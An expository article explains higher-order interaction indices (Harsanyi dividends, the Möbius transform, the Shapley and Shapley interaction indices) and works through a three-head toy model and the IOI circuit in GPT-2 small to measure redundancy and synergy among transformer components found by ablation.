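# Higher-order interaction indices for synergy and redundancy among model components

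## Why single ablations miss joint effects

An interaction index measures what two or more parts of a system do jointly, beyond what each does alone. The mathematics comes largely from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve together, and statisticians use closely related mathematics to analyse experiments with several factors. In machine learning, researchers first applied such indices to a model's inputs, for instance to pairs of words that change a prediction only in combination. They now also apply them to a model's internal parts.

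The model components discussed here are mostly parts of transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies how such networks arrive at their outputs, relies heavily on ablation, which means switching off a part and measuring how much worse the model does. Researchers usually ablate one part at a time and rank the parts by the damage. This ranking goes wrong when parts can stand in for one another, because removing either of two interchangeable parts does no damage, even though removing both may make the model fail completely. In the post *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris write that anyone who does not measure interactions is assuming that they are zero. They give the example of a classifier that detects French. Replacing any single word of a long French sentence with an English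 one leaves the classifier's verdict unchanged, so testing one word at a time would suggest that no word matters.

### The removable parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, the residual stream, for each token position. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the stream as a shared channel. It starts as the token embeddings, and then each attention head and MLP (multilayer perceptron) block takes the current stream as input and adds its output back. Attention heads carry information between token positions, and MLP blocks transform each position separately. At the end, the model converts the stream into a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token.

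Since the contributions add up, an experimenter can delete a single term from the sum. In the notation of *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), the output of attention layer *l* is

$$a^{(l)} = \sum_i \xi_i^{(l)}\, h_i^{(l)} W_{O,i}^{(l)}$$

where $h_i$ is the result that head *i* computes, $W_{O,i}$ is that head's slice of the matrix that maps results into the stream, and $\xi_i$ is a gate, 1 for on and 0 for off. Closing the gate removes the head's direct contribution to the logits and also everything that later layers would have made of it.

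The placement of the gate can greatly change the results. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads. On a word-copying task, the head effects measured with this code were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

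Heads and MLP blocks are coarse units. A finer one comes from the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active units. Each unit has a direction in the model's activation space, and that direction is an SAE feature. To ablate a set of features, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts each feature's activation $f_i$ times its direction $d_i$ from the stream:

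$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i$$

Whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct is left unchanged. In all these cases, a *component* is any part of a model that an experimenter can switch off separately. The five models that Li and Subramani studied each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons.

### A task and a metric

Much of the work on interactions between components uses one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". IOI became a standard test case after Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small performs it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads.

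The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this metric because it is continuous, cancels anything that raises both logits equally, and is mostly linear in the residual stream. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend it, partly because it can reveal components that hurt performance.

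Using a linear metric is especially important when measuring joint effects. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting level. Two components whose effects simply add in logits would therefore appear to interact when scored by probability. Accuracy can hide effects because it cannot fall below 0%, the score GPT-2 small got on Huang's arithmetic task. If removing one component already reduces accuracy to 0%, removing a second will appear to have no effect. The logit difference can also mislead because it can rise when the wrong answer's logit falls, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

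### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Switching a component off means replacing its output, and researchers commonly use one of three replacements. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's output on one other input.

Wang and colleagues first tried replacing activations with zeros and got noisy results. They objected that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant, which zeroing removes along with the information. Huang adds that zeroing a head produces activations that did not occur in training, so some of the damage may come from unfamiliar inputs to later layers. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference set and removes whatever varies, so the choice of set matters. For the IOI task, Wang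 and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar and removes the information that one name occurs twice. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept that information, because every one of them repeats a name.

Studies differ in what they substitute for an ablated component's output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list mean ablation for the original IOI work and resampling for several of its successors. An effect size is specific to the replacement used, but the choice does not always change a study's conclusions. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with means and reached the same conclusions.

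Resampling uses a clean input, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted input, on which it does not. *Noising* puts corrupted activations into a clean run to find which components break the behaviour when replaced. *Denoising* puts clean activations into a corrupted run to find which components restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric, because noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient.

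Noising and denoising the same component can give very different effect sizes. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9) on the IOI task. Noising the head lowered the logit difference by 0.294, while denoising it raised the logit difference by 2.575. Both figures are valid, and they differ because the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt when the head is noised and on the corrupted prompt when it is denoised.

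### Coalitions, contexts and the second difference

Game theory provides notation for which other components are intact when one is ablated. The studied components are the players. A *coalition* S is the set of players we leave intact while ablating the rest, and the *value function* v(S) is the model's score on the chosen metric in that state. Parts of the model outside the study stay on throughout. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) treat attention heads as players, with a gate for each head. Their v is the task score minus the score with every head off, so the empty coalition has value 0.

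From here on, the default is the presence convention, which scores a set of components by what it achieves when intact, so higher values are better. Some authors use the damage convention, which scores a set by how much harm removing it does. A pair's interaction has opposite signs under the two conventions.

In a toy model with three heads, heads A and B can each supply the same piece of information, and head C turns it into the answer. The model scores 1 when C and at least one of A and B are intact, and 0 otherwise.

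| Intact (coalition S) | Ablated | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C | 0 |
| A | B, C | 0 |
| B | A, C | 0 |
| C | A, B | 0 |
| A, B | C | 0 |
| A, C | B | 1 |
| B, C | A | 1 |
| A, B, C | none | 1 |

Ablating A alone from the intact model leaves the score at 1, as does ablating B alone, while ablating C alone lowers it to 0. Ablating A and B together also lowers the score to 0, but the single ablations suggest that only C matters. Restoring one head at a time to a model with all three ablated is even less informative, because no single head raises the score.

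Measuring a joint effect takes four runs. Pick a pair i and j and a *context* T, the set of other components that stay intact meanwhile. Let $G_i(T) = v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)$ be the gain from adding i to T. The *second difference* is

$$G_i(T \cup \{j\}) - G_i(T)$$

which is the gain from adding i when j is present, minus the gain from adding i when j is absent. The scores with both or neither of the pair intact therefore count positively, and the two scores with only one intact count negatively. If the two components simply add, the second difference is 0. For A and C with B present, it is (1 − 1) − (0 − 0) = 0, because B already supplies what A would. With B absent it is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1, because A and C are now useless without each other. For A and B, the second difference is −1 with C present and 0 with C absent.

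Even in a three-head model, a pair has a separate joint effect for each context. Among n components, a pair has 2^(n−2) contexts, which is more than 10^42 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. An interaction index combines these joint effects into one number, and indices differ mainly in how they weight the contexts.

The puzzle of head 9.9 has the same form, with the head as one player and everything that bypasses it as the other. Noising measures the head's effect when the rest of the model is clean, and denoising measures it when the rest is corrupted. The difference between the two effects, 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, is a second difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that every noising measurement of a single component contains such a term.

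Averaging over contexts is an old idea for single players. Lloyd Shapley introduced what is now the Shapley value in 1953, as Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, recounts, and Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In symbols,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

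where π runs over all orderings of the n players and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players that come before i: the Shapley value is the average gain from adding i over all orders in which the players could arrive.

In the toy model, C completes a working set in four of the six orders, and A and B in one each, so C's Shapley value is 2/3 and A and B get 1/6 each. This gives A and B credit where single ablation gave them zero, but it does not show how the heads depend on each other. A model in which the three heads independently contributed 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 would have the same Shapley values and no interactions. Exact values also take a lot of computation because they require a score for every coalition. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) gives the number as 2^N evaluations for N heads and uses sampling instead.

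### The IOI circuit

The toy model simplifies and exaggerates what Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Their circuit, the subset of components they considered responsible for the behaviour, contains 26 heads. When they mean-ablated the other heads and left the MLPs intact, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

| Group | Heads (layer.head) | Role on "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" |
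|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Use that copy to signal the same repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Primary name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
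| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 11.9, 11.2, 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1, 9.7, 9.0 | Take over part of the name movers' work after their removal |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. The groups form a chain in which duplicate-token and induction heads locate the repeated name, S-inhibition heads pass the result on, and name movers write the answer. Only four of the eight heads in the backup group closely resemble name movers, and Wang and colleagues chose the group's members using an arbitrary threshold on their effect.

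When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three primary name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later found that removing the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The MLP blocks show a similar pattern. The model still did the task well when Wang and colleagues knocked out any single block after the first, but it could not do the task at all when they knocked out all of those blocks together.

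Large vision-language models show the same effect. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes ablating single heads in models that answer questions about images. For most samples, the logits barely moved, which the paper attributes to the work being spread over many heads. Such a null result is equally consistent with a head that does nothing and a head that other heads can substitute for.

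MacLeod and colleagues suggest a test for cases like these that takes little compute: ablate a group together and compare the damage with the sum of the damage from single ablations. A mismatch proves that some members interact, but doesn't identify which. The two amounts can also match when members interact, because interactions can cancel. In the toy model, ablating A, B and C separately does damage of 0, 0 and 1, and ablating all three heads together does damage of 1. The totals match even though A and B are complete substitutes and C is useless without one of them.

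## Harsanyi dividends and the Möbius transform

Joint effects can cancel in a group total, as they do when heads A, B and C are all off. Harsanyi dividends avoid this by giving every subset of components its own number. The dividend m(S) is the part of v(S) that no smaller subset of S accounts for. To find it, start from the empty set, work upwards, and subtract at each step the dividends of all smaller subsets. In terms of the scores, this gives

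$$\begin{aligned}
m(\emptyset) &= v(\emptyset)\\
m(i) &= v(i) - v(\emptyset)\\
m(ij) &= v(ij) - v(i) - v(j) + v(\emptyset)\\
m(ijk) &= v(ijk) - v(ij) - v(ik) - v(jk) + v(i) + v(j) + v(k) - v(\emptyset)
\end{aligned}$$

The signs alternate with the size of the subset. With |S| for the number of components in S, the general formula is

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

The Möbius transform converts the table of scores into the table of dividends. For a pair, the dividend is the second difference in the empty context, where every other studied component is off. Dividends also have other names. *shapiq* (2024), which presents software for computing interaction indices, mentions "Möbius transform", "Harsanyi dividend" and "internal interaction index", and some papers on neural networks use the term "AND interactions".

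### The dividends of the three-head model

The toy model needs C and at least one of A and B to score 1, which gives these dividends:

| S | v(S) | Sum of the dividends of smaller subsets | m(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 2 | −1 |

A and C form a working set, and so do B and C, so each of these pairs has a dividend of 1. These dividends sum to 2, but the intact model scores only 1, so the triple has a dividend of −1. The negative dividend corrects for double counting. It does not indicate interference among the three heads, since no head in the model ever lowers the score.

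The whole table can be written as the polynomial v = ac + bc − abc, where a, b and c are each 1 if that head is intact and 0 if it is ablated. Every table of scores has exactly one such polynomial without squared variables, and its coefficients are the dividends. In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) use this fact to build a fast method for computing interactions.

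The dividend of AB is 0, even though A and B are perfect substitutes, because a dividend measures a group with everything outside the group absent. When C is absent, neither A nor B contributes anything, so neither can replace the other's contribution. Dehez (2015) shows more generally, in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, that if player j contributes nothing without player i, then every set that contains j but not i has a dividend of 0. C is necessary in this sense for both A and B, so m(A), m(B) and m(AB) are all 0.

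The redundancy shows up in m(ABC) instead. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the joint effect of a group in a context T is a sum of dividends, one for each way of adding members of T to the group. For a pair, the second difference in context T is

$$\sum_{L \subseteq T} m(L \cup \{i,j\})$$

With C present, the second difference of A and B is therefore m(AB) + m(ABC) = 0 − 1 = −1, as before. The same rule for a single head explains why ablating A alone has no measured effect, since removing A from the intact model reduces the value by m(A) + m(AB) + m(AC) + m(ABC) = 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

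Judged by its pair dividends alone, this model has two cases of synergy and no redundancy. Scoring each set by the damage its removal causes, which game theorists call the dual game, would give different dividends.

### Rebuilding the scores

No information is lost in the Möbius transform. Adding up the dividends of all subsets of S, including S itself, gives back the score of S:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T)$$

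*Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) verifies this by inserting the definition of m and collecting terms. The score v(R) of a subset R appears once for every set T that lies between R and S, with the sign (−1)^(|T|−|R|). Suppose S has d more members than R. Then there are "d choose k" sets T with k members more than R, and the total coefficient of v(R) is

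$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{d}{k} (-1)^k = (1-1)^d$$

This is 0 whenever d is at least 1. When R is S itself, d is 0 and the coefficient is 1, so only v(S) remains.

The dividends are also the only numbers that give every set's score when summed over its subsets. The score of the empty set determines m(∅), the scores of single components then determine their dividends, and so on for larger sets. Since m(∅) = v(∅), the dividends of all non-empty sets sum to v(all) − v(∅), a property game theorists call efficiency. They usually set v(∅) to 0, but a language model with all the studied heads ablated can still have a non-zero logit difference.

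### Bargaining, counting and unanimity games

The economist John Harsanyi introduced dividends in 1959 in a theory of bargaining. The members of every coalition agree on a dividend, and a player's payoff is the sum of the dividends from all the coalitions the player belongs to. Harsanyi's 1963 paper covered games in which players cannot pay one another in a common currency. *The Harsanyi Value* (Hart, 1994) explains that the solution gives each player a weight that makes utilities comparable, and each member of a coalition then receives the same weighted dividend from it.

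When players can pay one another, a coalition can always afford its own dividend and those of its subcoalitions, because the inversion formula guarantees that they add up to exactly what the coalition earns. If a dividend is negative, the members pay that amount instead of receiving it. In the toy model, the pairs AC and BC each have a dividend of 1, and the trio ABC has a dividend of −1.

The mathematics is older and developed separately in number theory and combinatorics. Möbius derived an inversion formula for whole numbers ordered by divisibility in 1832. Rota (1964), in *On the Foundations of Combinatorial Theory I. Theory of Möbius Functions*, made inversion a general tool for any partially ordered set in which only finitely many elements lie between any two. For the integers in their usual order, inversion recovers a sequence from its running total by subtracting neighbouring terms.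 For subsets ordered by inclusion, it gives the alternating signs of the dividend formula, familiar from inclusion-exclusion. Rota credited Weisner, Philip Hall and Ward with earlier statements of the theorem, but noted that they had not pursued its uses in counting. More recently, *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) defines dividends where only some coalitions can form, and *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions on weighted directed acyclic multigraphs* (Forré and Jansma, 2025) defines them for vector-valued scores on networks of one-way links without cycles.

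In game theory, the inversion formula has a concrete reading in terms of unanimity games. The unanimity game for a set T pays 1 when all members of T are present and 0 otherwise:

$$u_T(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T \subseteq S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It has a single non-zero dividend, which is 1 for T. Shapley showed in 1953 that these games form a basis, so every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. The weights are the dividends:

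$$v = \sum_{T} m(T)\, u_T$$

The toy model is u_AC + u_BC − u_ABC. Each unanimity game is a logical AND over its set, so the Möbius transform describes any model as a sum of ANDs with positive or negative weights.

### Dividends of the logic gates

This description is compact for some functions and clumsy for others.

| Function | Each single input | Each pair | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two inputs | 0 | 1 | – |
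| OR of two inputs | 1 | −1 | – |
| XOR of two inputs | 1 | −2 | – |
| OR of three inputs | 1 | −1 | 1 |

XOR is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Each input is worth 1 alone and the two together are worth 0, so the pair's dividend is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. With OR, the two together are worth 1, so the pair's dividend is −1. Both dividends are negative, although either input can substitute for the other in OR, while adding the second input in XOR cancels the effect of the first.

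The sign of a dividend is harder to interpret at higher orders. In a three-input OR, the inputs are complete substitutes, yet the triple has a positive dividend. The single inputs contribute 3 and the pairs subtract 3, so the triple must add 1 for the total to be 1. An OR of k inputs has a non-zero dividend for each of its 2^k − 1 non-empty subsets, with signs that alternate by subset size. A positive dividend for a large group therefore does not by itself show that its members are complements.

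*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses separate OR terms alongside AND terms to explain a network's output in terms of its input words. The four words "raining cats and dogs" suit an AND term, because masking any one of them destroys the idiom. "Boring" and "disappointing" in a film review suit an OR term, because either word is enough to make the review negative. One of the paper's examples contains the single term x₄ OR x₅, which would take three terms with ANDs alone: x₄ + x₅ − (x₄ AND x₅).

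Mixing the two kinds of term makes explanations shorter but no longer unique. Chen and colleagues searched twice, from different initial values, for the sparsest mixture that explained a BERT model's output for a sentence. The 100 largest interactions from each search overlapped by only 21%. Plain dividends are unique because a table of scores determines them completely.

### The cost of a full table and the growth of noise

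Computing every dividend for n components requires a score for each of the 2^n coalitions. That is 1,024 scores for ten components and about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. The benchmark in *shapiq* includes precomputed scores only for games with at most 16 players (65,536 coalitions).

A single dividend takes far less computation because it uses only the subsets of S. The dividends of all pairs among GPT-2 small's 144 heads need 10,441 coalitions, but at least 142 heads are off in each one. The IOI circuit passes information through a chain of several groups of heads, so two heads are unlikely to do much without the rest of the chain. If a behaviour strictly requires k heads, every dividend below order k is 0. The low-order dividends that are easy to compute may therefore capture little of what the model does.

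Not every dividend has to be computed if most are 0, and *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) argues that trained networks have few large ones. Kang (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, presents an algorithm that, under certain assumptions, recovers K non-zero dividends among n inputs from a number of scores proportional to K × n. If no interaction involves more than t inputs, this number grows as K × t × log n.

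Noise is a separate problem. A dividend of order k is a signed sum of 2^k scores, and every score comes with some error, for instance because it averages over a limited sample of prompts. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², they accumulate whatever their signs, and their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}[m(S)] = 2^{|S|}\sigma^2$$

The standard error of a dividend is twice that of a single coalition's score for a pair, and 32 times that of a single score for a group of ten. Estimating the group of ten's dividend as precisely as a single score would take 1,024 times as many samples per coalition. Errors that shift all coalitions' scores equally cancel because the signs in the dividend's sum add up to 0, so it helps to score every coalition on the same prompts.

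Systematic errors can be worse. Many methods fit a simpler function, called a surrogate, to a sample of the model's scores and compute interactions from the surrogate. Heidari and colleagues show that if the surrogate is off by at most ε on each score, a k-way interaction can be off by as much as 2^k × ε, which is 4ε for a pair and 1,024ε for a group of ten. *SPEX* (2025), a method for finding interactions among the inputs of large language models, fits its surrogate with the Fourier transform, which keeps small errors in the scores small, and then derives AND terms from the fitted function. This avoids magnifying noise during the fit, but the conversion to AND terms can still magnify any remaining error.

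Experiments on input noise give more mixed results. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) added small random perturbations to networks' inputs and found that the variance of the dividends rose roughly exponentially with order. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) also found low-order interactions more stable, but the median ratio of noise to signal was about the same at every order, because the high-order signals were stronger too. Sampling error has no such offset, because it depends on the number of terms in the sum regardless of the size of the dividend.

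### From dividends to the Shapley value and other indices

Since a full table is long and its high-order entries are noisy, researchers usually condense it into fewer numbers. The Shapley value does this for single players by splitting every dividend equally among the members of its set:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

In the unanimity game for T, a player adds value only by arriving last among T's members. In a random order, each member is last with probability 1/|T|, so each gets 1/|T| and everyone else gets 0. The Shapley value of a weighted sum of games is the same weighted sum of their Shapley values, so the formula follows. In the toy model, C gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, while A and B each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, which matches the averages over the six orders.

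The dividends need not be divided equally, and Dehez describes a family of payoffs that result from other divisions. For example, giving each dividend entirely to whichever member comes last in a fixed order produces the players' marginal contributions in that order. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, object to the equal split when inputs change gradually. A loan applicant's score may rise when the applicant opens a checking account and clears a poor credit history, with a bonus for doing both. If the bonus begins to build only once the account is open, they argue, the account should be assigned more than half of it. Their alternative follows the model's output as the inputs move from their starting values to their final ones, and it changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases in a standard credit dataset. When each input changes in a single step from off to on, their method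 reduces to the equal split, so the objection does not apply to experiments in which a head is either intact or ablated.

Other values weight the same dividends differently. The Banzhaf value averages a player's contribution over all contexts equally. This multiplies each dividend by 2^(1−|S|), as *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) notes, so a player receives half of a pair's dividend, as under Shapley, but a quarter of a triple's instead of a third. Without interactions, every dividend above order one is 0 and all such averages equal m(i).

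The same reasoning covers indices for groups, since each joint effect that they average is a sum of dividends. More generally, *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that any index that is linear in v follows from its values on the unanimity games. For a group G,

$$I_v(G) = \sum_T m(T)\, I_{u_T}(G)$$

The designer of an index therefore has to decide how much of each dividend m(T) each group G should receive. In the toy model, the pair A and B has a dividend of 0, so its index depends only on how much the pair receives of the −1 dividend of A, B and C together.

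## The Shapley interaction index

The Shapley interaction index averages a group's joint effect over all contexts, and for a single component it equals the Shapley value. For A and B, the index adds half of the triple's dividend of −1 to their own dividend of 0. The resulting score of −1/2 reflects redundancy that their own dividend does not show.

### From Owen to Grabisch and Roubens

The index builds on the polynomial form of a game, which for the toy model is ac + bc − abc, where each variable is 0 or 1. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, let the variables take any value between 0 and 1. The extended function g(a, b, c) is the expected score when the heads are independently intact with probabilities a, b and c.

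Derivatives of g are then expected effects. The slope in a, which is c − bc, is the expected gain from switching A on. The cross-derivative in a and b, which is −c, is the expected second difference of A and B. To get one number from each, set all the probabilities to the same x and average over x from 0 to 1:

$$\int_0^1 (x - x^2)\,dx = \tfrac{1}{6} \qquad\qquad \int_0^1 (-x)\,dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}$$

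The first result is A's Shapley value and the second is the Shapley interaction index of A and B. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens show in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* that the method works for groups of any size, and they credit Owen with the result for single players.

Owen also defined the pair index in 1972, according to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it about twenty years later while studying decisions that depend on several criteria. In a 1993 symposium paper in Japanese, they used multiattribute utility theory to derive an index for how two criteria interact. Grabisch extended it to larger groups in 1997. Grabisch and Roubens provided the axioms in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999). They wrote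 that, as far as they knew, cooperative game theory had never considered interaction, and they cited Owen's 1972 paper only for the multilinear extension.

### How the index weights contexts

Write N for the set of all n components, t for the size of a context T, and Δ_ij v(T) for the second difference of i and j in that context. The pair index is

$$I(ij) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{1}{n-1}\binom{n-2}{t}^{-1} \Delta_{ij} v(T)$$

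A pair's context can have any size from 0 to n − 2. The Shapley interaction index gives each of these n − 1 sizes the same total weight, split equally among the contexts of that size. For two of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, each size gets 1/143. Only one context has all the other heads off, so it gets the full 1/143, as does the one with all the others on. More than 10^41 contexts have exactly 71 heads on, and they share 1/143. Weighting every context equally instead gives the Banzhaf interaction index.

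For a group S of s components, the joint effect in context T is the signed sum

$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{s-|L|}\, v(T \cup L)$$

For a triple, this is the change in any two members' second difference when the third member joins the context. The general index is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{t!\,(n-t-s)!}{(n-s+1)!}\, \Delta_S v(T)$$

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) describes a random process that produces these weights. The process fuses the members of S into one artificial player, puts this player and the n − s others in a random order, and measures the joint effect of S using the players that come before it as the context. I(S) is the average of this effect over all orders. The fused player is equally likely to land in any position, so every context size has the same weight.

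Averaging the results of this procedure over a sample of random orders gives a simple estimate of the index, and takes four model runs per order for a pair. *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (2026) lists SHAP-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ as more specialised methods that also use sampled coalitions.

The random order also explains how the index divides up dividends. Take the unanimity game for a set T that contains S. The joint effect of S is 1 if all the other members of T are already present, and 0 otherwise. The fused player must therefore come after the |T| − |S| other members, and the probability of this is 1/(|T| − |S| + 1). Since any game is a weighted sum of unanimity games,

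$$I(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}$$

The index credits a group with all of its own dividend, half the dividend of each set that contains the group and one more member, a third when there are two more members, and so on. For a single component, the dividend of each set T that contains it is divided by |T|, which is the equal split of the Shapley value.

### The index on the three-head model

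Applied to the toy model's dividends, the formula gives these indices:

| Group | Own dividend | Share of larger sets' dividends | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 − 1/3 | 1/6 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 − 1/3 | 1/6 |
| C | 0 | 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A, B | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| A, C | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| B, C | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| A, B, C | −1 | – | −1 |

Averaging over contexts gives the same numbers. Each pair has two contexts, with the third head off or on, and each context has weight 1/2. The second differences of A and B are 0 and −1, which average to −1/2, and those of A and C are 1 and 0, which average to 1/2. The triple has only the empty context, so its index is its dividend.

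The pair scores have the expected signs, negative for the two substitutes and positive for the pairs whose members depend on each other. But each score is an average over different situations. A and C depend on each other completely when B is off and not at all when B is on, yet their score of 1/2 would be the same if their second difference were always 1/2. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel. If two heads had a second difference of 1 with a third head off and −1 with it on, their index would be 0. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore warn that a zero does not mean a group has no interaction, only that it has no simultaneous interaction on average.

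### What the axioms do

Grabisch and Roubens prove that only one index satisfies four axioms and equals the Shapley value for single players. They take v(∅) to be 0.

*Linearity* requires the index of a weighted sum of games to be the same weighted sum of their indices. This excludes, for example, using the largest or median second difference across contexts as the index. In the proof, linearity means that I(S) must be a weighted sum of the scores v(T), with fixed weights. It is also convenient in experiments, because the interaction computed from the average logit difference over many prompts equals the average of the interactions computed for each prompt.

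The *dummy* axiom concerns a player i that adds the same amount, v(i), to every coalition. The index of i alone must be v(i), and the index of every larger group that includes i must be 0. A pair's joint score v(ij) therefore cannot serve as its interaction index, since it can be large even when neither player affects what the other adds.

The proof starts with a game in which a coalition scores 1 if it contains every player except possibly i, and 0 otherwise. Player i is a dummy, so I(ij) must be 0. Only the full set N and N without i have nonzero scores, so their coefficients must cancel. Repeating the argument with smaller sets shows that T and T ∪ {i} have opposite coefficients, as do T and T ∪ {j}. The scores of T, T ∪ {i}, T ∪ {j} and T ∪ {i, j} must then appear with the signs +, −, − and +, which makes a second difference. Any pair index that satisfies linearity and the dummy axiom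 is therefore a weighted sum of second differences.

*Symmetry* requires that relabelling the players does not change the results. The weight of a context can then depend only on its size, the size of the group and the total number of players. An index that gave extra weight to contexts with the early-layer heads intact would fail this axiom, although someone might want such an index because a transformer's layers run in a fixed order.

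These three axioms leave the weights for each context size open. For single players, adding efficiency settles them and gives the Shapley value. For groups, Grabisch and Roubens add the *recursive* axiom, which for a pair is

$$I(ij) = \phi_i(\text{with } j \text{ always present}) - \phi_i(\text{with } j \text{ always absent})$$

Both terms are Shapley values in games with n − 1 players, because j is fixed as either present or absent. In each context, the difference between the terms is the second difference of i and j multiplied by the Shapley weight for n − 1 players, which is the weight in the pair formula. For a triple, the axiom sets the interaction equal to the interaction of two members with the third always present, minus their interaction with the third always absent. The same rule extends to larger groups.

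In the toy model, head A is worth 0 if B is always present, because B makes A redundant. If B is always absent, both A and C are needed, so A is worth 1/2. The difference is −1/2, as before. For the triple, the index of A and B is −1 if C is always present and 0 if C is always absent, so the triple's index is −1.

Grabisch and Roubens also give a second version of the axiom, in which I(ij) is the value of i and j merged into one player, minus both the value of i with j removed and the value of j with i removed. For A and B this is 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2. They prove that the two versions are equivalent given the other three axioms.

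### Is the recursive axiom natural?

Fujimoto and colleagues call the recursive axiom technical and "tailor-made" because it determines every group's index from the single-player values, so the other axioms in the theorem only fix those values. The criticism is fair, since anyone who accepts the recursive axiom has already accepted the index for groups, and the uniqueness theorem adds little support for it.

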